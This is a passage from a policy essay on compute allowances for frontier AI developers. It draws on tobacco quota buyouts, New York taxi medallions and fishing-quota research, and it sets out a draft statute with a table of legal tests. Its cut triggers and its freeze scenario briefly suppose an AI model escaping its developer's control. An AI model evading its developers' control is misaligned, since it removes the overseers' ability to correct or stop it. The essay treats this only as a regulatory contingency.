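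In 2004 Congress abolished the tobacco quotas and promised $9.6 billion in compensation over ten years. Quota owners received $7 a pound, which Dohlman and colleagues equate to 16 to 21 years of rent, and active growers received $3. About 358,000 landlords who grew no tobacco were eligible, along with almost 57,000 growers. A levy on cigarette manufacturers and importers funded the payments. Philip Morris, the largest American manufacturer, endorsed the idea of a buy-out. The price of tobacco leaf fell by more than a fifth in the year after the quotas ended.

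Permanent rights to 150 compute allowances a year bring in $4.5 billion a year at the original price of $30 million each, so buying them out at 16 years' rent would cost $72 billion. A levy on AI developers would mostly move money between Ash, Birch and Cedar, because the developers would both pay the levy and receive the buyout, whereas the tobacco levy took money from one group and gave it to another. The rest would have to come from taxpayers or from AI companies' customers.

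### New York's taxi medallions

A yellow cab in New York needs a medallion, a metal plate that serves as its licence. *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (Schisgall, 2024) reports that the price of a medallion rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, and the Manhattan Institute reports one sale at $1.26 million. Many drivers borrowed against the rising value to buy homes or educate their children, and some lenders pushed the price up by financing purchases at above-market prices.

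Kay wrote in 2004 that New York could no longer deregulate its taxis, because that would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned their cabs. Uber and Lyft later did much the same damage by competing with yellow cabs, without any change to the medallions. Medallion prices collapsed, and more than 2,000 drivers were left owing far more than their medallions were worth. Compute allowances would likewise lose value without any cut if developers found a way to train models outside the scheme, and the owners of those allowances would probably ask for help.

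The city first offered drivers up to $29,000 each in a $65 million programme. The drivers' union thought this was too little to persuade lenders to change the loans, and staged protests and a hunger strike. Under a 2022 deal, lenders reduced each loan to $200,000 and the city paid $30,000 of that. The driver repays the other $170,000 over 25 years, and a city fund of about $46 million covers defaults. The deal capped monthly payments at $1,234, down from an average of $2,200, according to New York City. By May 2024 it had helped almost 1,800 drivers and removed nearly $400 million of debt, for about $100 million of public money.

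Between 250 and 400 drivers got nothing, because their lenders refused to join and the city could not make them. One lender told Schisgall that it did not want to commit for 25 years. Some lenders had bought the loans at a discount and preferred to wait for full repayment or sell quickly. So a government that wants to help owners who have borrowed against their permits also has to bargain with their creditors.

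### Would AI companies get paid?

A few AI companies could agree on their demands much more easily than 415,000 tobacco landlords and growers did. They also have more money for lobbying, and they could threaten to move abroad. But farmers had votes in many districts, and taxi drivers on hunger strike attracted public sympathy. Few voters would want to pay several billion dollars to the shareholders of a frontier AI company.

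Developers would therefore probably be less able than farmers to win compensation, but more able to prevent the cut. California's industry got its reserve of extra allowances in roughly this way. Preventing the cut is worse for safety than compensating developers, because compensation at least leaves the lower cap in place.

If pension funds bought allowances as investments, or banks lent against them, a cut would hurt many people outside the AI industry, and developers would have many more allies in opposing it. A legislature can prevent this by letting only licensed developers hold allowances.

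### What an insecure right costs

Anything that makes an allowance easier to cut also makes it worth less to its holder. In *Capitalizing property rights insecurity in natural resource assets*, Grainger and Costello (2014) measured this effect in fishing quotas from New Zealand, Canada and the United States. They found that quota prices reflected the risks of ownership disputes, illegal fishing and government revocation.

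An earlier version of the study, Grainger and Costello (2011), in *The Value of Secure Property Rights*, sets out the method. A fisherman who leases quota pays for one year's fishing, while one who buys it also pays for every later year. Let R be the lease price divided by the sale price, and let δ be the interest rate. If the right is certain to last for ever and the yearly profit is steady, then

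R = δ/(1 + δ).

If buyers believe that the government will revoke the right with probability θ each year, the sale price falls but the lease price doesn't, so

R = (δ + θ)/(1 + δ).

Rearranging gives the probability that buyers must have in mind:

θ = R(1 + δ) − δ.

With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a lease price at 15 per cent of the sale price, θ is about 11 per cent a year. The ratio is useful because fish prices and fishing costs affect lease and sale prices alike, so they largely cancel out.

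Grainger and Costello compared average yearly prices, controlling for interest rates and, in their fuller models, for trends in catches and fish prices. The ratio was lowest in New Zealand, where quota is permanent and banks accept it as collateral. It was 6 to 14 percentage points higher in the United States, where the law lets the government revoke quota without compensation. Canada's ratio was also higher than New Zealand's in most versions, but less consistently than the US ratio.

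The American figures come from only four fisheries, and other differences between the countries could explain part of the gap. American banks were generally unwilling to lend against quota, which would lower its price, though Grainger and Costello regard that as one of the ways insecurity lowers the price. They didn't test whether owners with insecure rights invest less. They also accept that if insecurity changes only quota prices, it may shift wealth between people without making society poorer.

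Their results for New Zealand suggest that holders can have secure title to quota without knowing how much fish it will let them catch. The ratio of yearly rent to sale price was about four points lower there from 1992, so buyers were paying more for each dollar of rent. Grainger and Costello credit the government's buy-backs and its settlement of Maori fishing claims. But by 1992 the government had also turned fixed tonnages into shares and stopped buying back quota when it lowered catch limits, so buyers evidently still valued a permanent right to an uncertain amount of fish.

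The longer an allowance lasts, the more the risk of revocation lowers its price. Suppose an allowance entitles its holder to one unit of compute a year for ten years, worth $30 million each year, and buyers want a 10 per cent return. If the allowance is secure, they will pay about $203 million. If they expect an 11 per cent chance of revocation each year, they will pay about $138 million, a third less. A one-year allowance with the same risk loses only 11 per cent. When the state auctions allowances, it bears this loss through lower bids.

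Insecure allowances would discourage some investment in data centres, which a safety regulator may not mind. The regulator may be more concerned that developers who fear a freeze will use their allowances early in the year, as fishermen race to fish when they expect the season to close. Insecurity also makes allowances worth less, so the threat of confiscating them deters cheating less.

*Property Rights, Regulatory Capture, and Exploitation of Natural Resources* (Costello and Grainger, 2015) found that regulators manage fish stocks more conservatively when companies hold strong individual rights to them. A likely reason is that someone with a lasting share of a fishery gains from a healthy stock and so has less reason to lobby for a larger catch. AI developers would have less of this incentive, because compute they forgo this year does not produce more compute next year. They would gain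 from a cut mainly if it prevented a disaster that would have ruined the industry, so the case for long and secure rights seems weaker for compute than for fish.

### A draft allowance

The following design gives holders secure title for a short time, but the amount they hold can change. Each feature weakens some claim or demand for payment but also has a drawback.

The regulator can give allowances a short life by auctioning them every autumn for the following year, issuing them in four quarterly batches, and letting them expire on 31 December. Ash then never owns a 2035 allowance that it could sell or claim to have lost, which weakens the transitional gains trap. A mid-year cut falls mostly on batches that the regulator hasn't issued, and these are harder to claim compensation for than allowances already in an account. The drawback is that a developer can't be sure of having allowances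 throughout the life of a data centre. The statute should also call each year's allowances a new permission, to close off Cedar's renewal argument.

Under a **share-based quantity**, bidders buy a percentage of the cap. If Ash buys 46.7 per cent, it gets 70 allowances under a cap of 150 and 49 if the cap is cut to 105. It can hardly claim that the state took 21 specific allowances from it, a claim that matters most under the European Convention. But developers carry the risk of every cut, so they will bid less.

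**Express power to reduce or suspend.** The statute should name the regulator and cover allowances that companies have paid for. A clause might read:

> "The regulator may reduce, suspend or cancel allowances, including allowances sold at auction, on any ground in section 5. It must apply the same percentage to every holder, except as a penalty. An allowance is not property, and the regulator owes no compensation except under section 9."

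This answers the argument that defeated the Environmental Protection Agency in 2008 and weakens a claim under the Fifth Amendment. Cutting every developer's allowances by the same percentage keeps a government from punishing one of them and protects the state from a complaint that it singled out a foreign company. A dishonest government could still threaten the whole industry with cuts.

**Stated triggers.** Section 5 would list the grounds for a cut:

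- a measured gain in algorithmic efficiency
- a test showing that a model has a listed dangerous ability
- a serious incident, such as a model operating outside its developer's control
- a comparable danger, if the regulator publishes its evidence within 14 days

A cut on one of these grounds is harder to attack as arbitrary in an American court or as unfair before an investment tribunal. But any list leaves developers room to argue about whether an event fits it. The last ground reduces that problem by giving officials more discretion, but the list was meant to limit their discretion.

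Each year the regulator publishes a forecast range for the next cap. Given the evidence on how quickly algorithms improve, holding effective compute steady after a cap of 150 would require a cap between 28 and 83 the following year. Because the range gives no one a precise assurance, it weakens claims based on legitimate expectations. Lenders will plan for 28, so financing will cost more. The regulator must also describe the range as a forecast, not a promise.

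**Limits on banking and collateral.** If allowances expire each December, holders can't build up a stock of old ones that would delay a cut or lead to disputes. Banning their use as collateral would keep lenders from holding out against cuts, as they did with taxi medallions. Expiry wastes some allowances at the end of each year and may encourage developers to use up what they have left, even on pointless work. The collateral ban would hurt small developers most, because they have fewer other assets. It would also only partly work, since banks could lend against chips, which lose value when the cap falls, and would still have a reason to oppose cuts.

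**A review body.** An independent panel would hear challenges to a cut within 30 days, while the cut stayed in force. A prompt hearing makes it harder for a developer to claim it was denied a fair procedure, and helps a British or European court find that the regulator struck a fair balance. But panel members would need access to developers' secrets, and many of the people who understand the evidence have worked for those developers. Developers could also use the panel to press for delay. It should therefore be able to correct measurement errors but not to replace the regulator's view of how much risk is acceptable with its own.

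Under a hardship relief clause, the regulator refunds the auction price of any allowance it cancels for reasons other than a penalty. It keeps each year's auction revenue in a separate account until December so that money is available for refunds, as it was not in New Zealand. Refunds help the state in every legal system because they reduce the holder's loss, and they give legislators something to offer besides a looser cap. They also cost the treasury revenue, and a finance ministry that dislikes them may press the regulator not to cut allowances.

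### Four tests

No court has ruled on a compute allowance, so the judgments in the table are inferred from cases on pollution permits, fishing rights and farm quotas. They apply where the regulator follows the draft and officials have made no separate promises.

| Event | United States | Britain and the European Convention | EU law | Investment treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled fall | Claim almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails | Almost certainly fails | Very likely fails |
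| Three-month freeze after an incident | Probably fails, though idle chips give some grounds | Probably fails | Probably fails, since urgent public interest outweighs expectations | Depends on the treaty's security exception |
| 30% cut a week after an auction, with refund | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Serious if the regulator hid its plans |
| Abolition of the cap, with refund | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |
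| Abolition by banning the compute | Weak for allowances, serious for older chips | Uncertain for data centres | Uncertain for data centres | Strongest claim of all |

The formula lowers the cap from 150 to 60 on a schedule that developers know before they bid, so Ash loses nothing that it bought. But the draft does not stop developers from lobbying for an exemption every year.

In the freeze, a model escapes its developer's control in March and the regulator suspends all covered compute from April to June. The regulator can delay the second quarter's allowances, which only postpones the compute, or cancel them. Cancelling 37.5 allowances that sold for $30 million each would mean refunding $1.125 billion. Developers could still claim compensation for three months of idle chips, which the refund wouldn't cover. Courts have usually tolerated temporary bans, so that claim would probably fail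 unless the freeze lasted much longer.

The cut a week after the auction looks worst, because bidders will suspect the regulator knew it was coming. Refunding Ash $630 million for its 21 cancelled allowances would reduce its loss from about $830 million to about $200 million. This is more than fairness requires, because the allowances Ash keeps are already worth more than it paid for all 70, but it is a cheap way to answer a judge who thinks the state sold something and took it back. The regulator should also have to announce before each auction whether it is considering a cut, and to postpone the auction if it can't say. If the regulator conceals a cut it has already decided on, no clause in the statute is likely to make that look fair.

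If a government abolished the cap and let developers compute freely, the draft would have it refund unused allowances. That would cost at most one year's auction revenue, or $4.5 billion, compared with $72 billion to compensate holders of permanent rights at the price Congress paid for tobacco quotas. When Ontario abolished its cap in 2018, it made the mistake of refusing refunds to some of the companies that had just bought allowances.

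Banning all covered compute cheaply is much harder. The refund for allowances would be the same, but developers would own data centres full of chips they could no longer use for frontier work. None of the eight features would limit a claim for those chips, because that claim doesn't depend on the allowance statute. A government that wants the power to ban all computing above some level should expect to pay for at least part of the hardware that developers bought before the statute passed.
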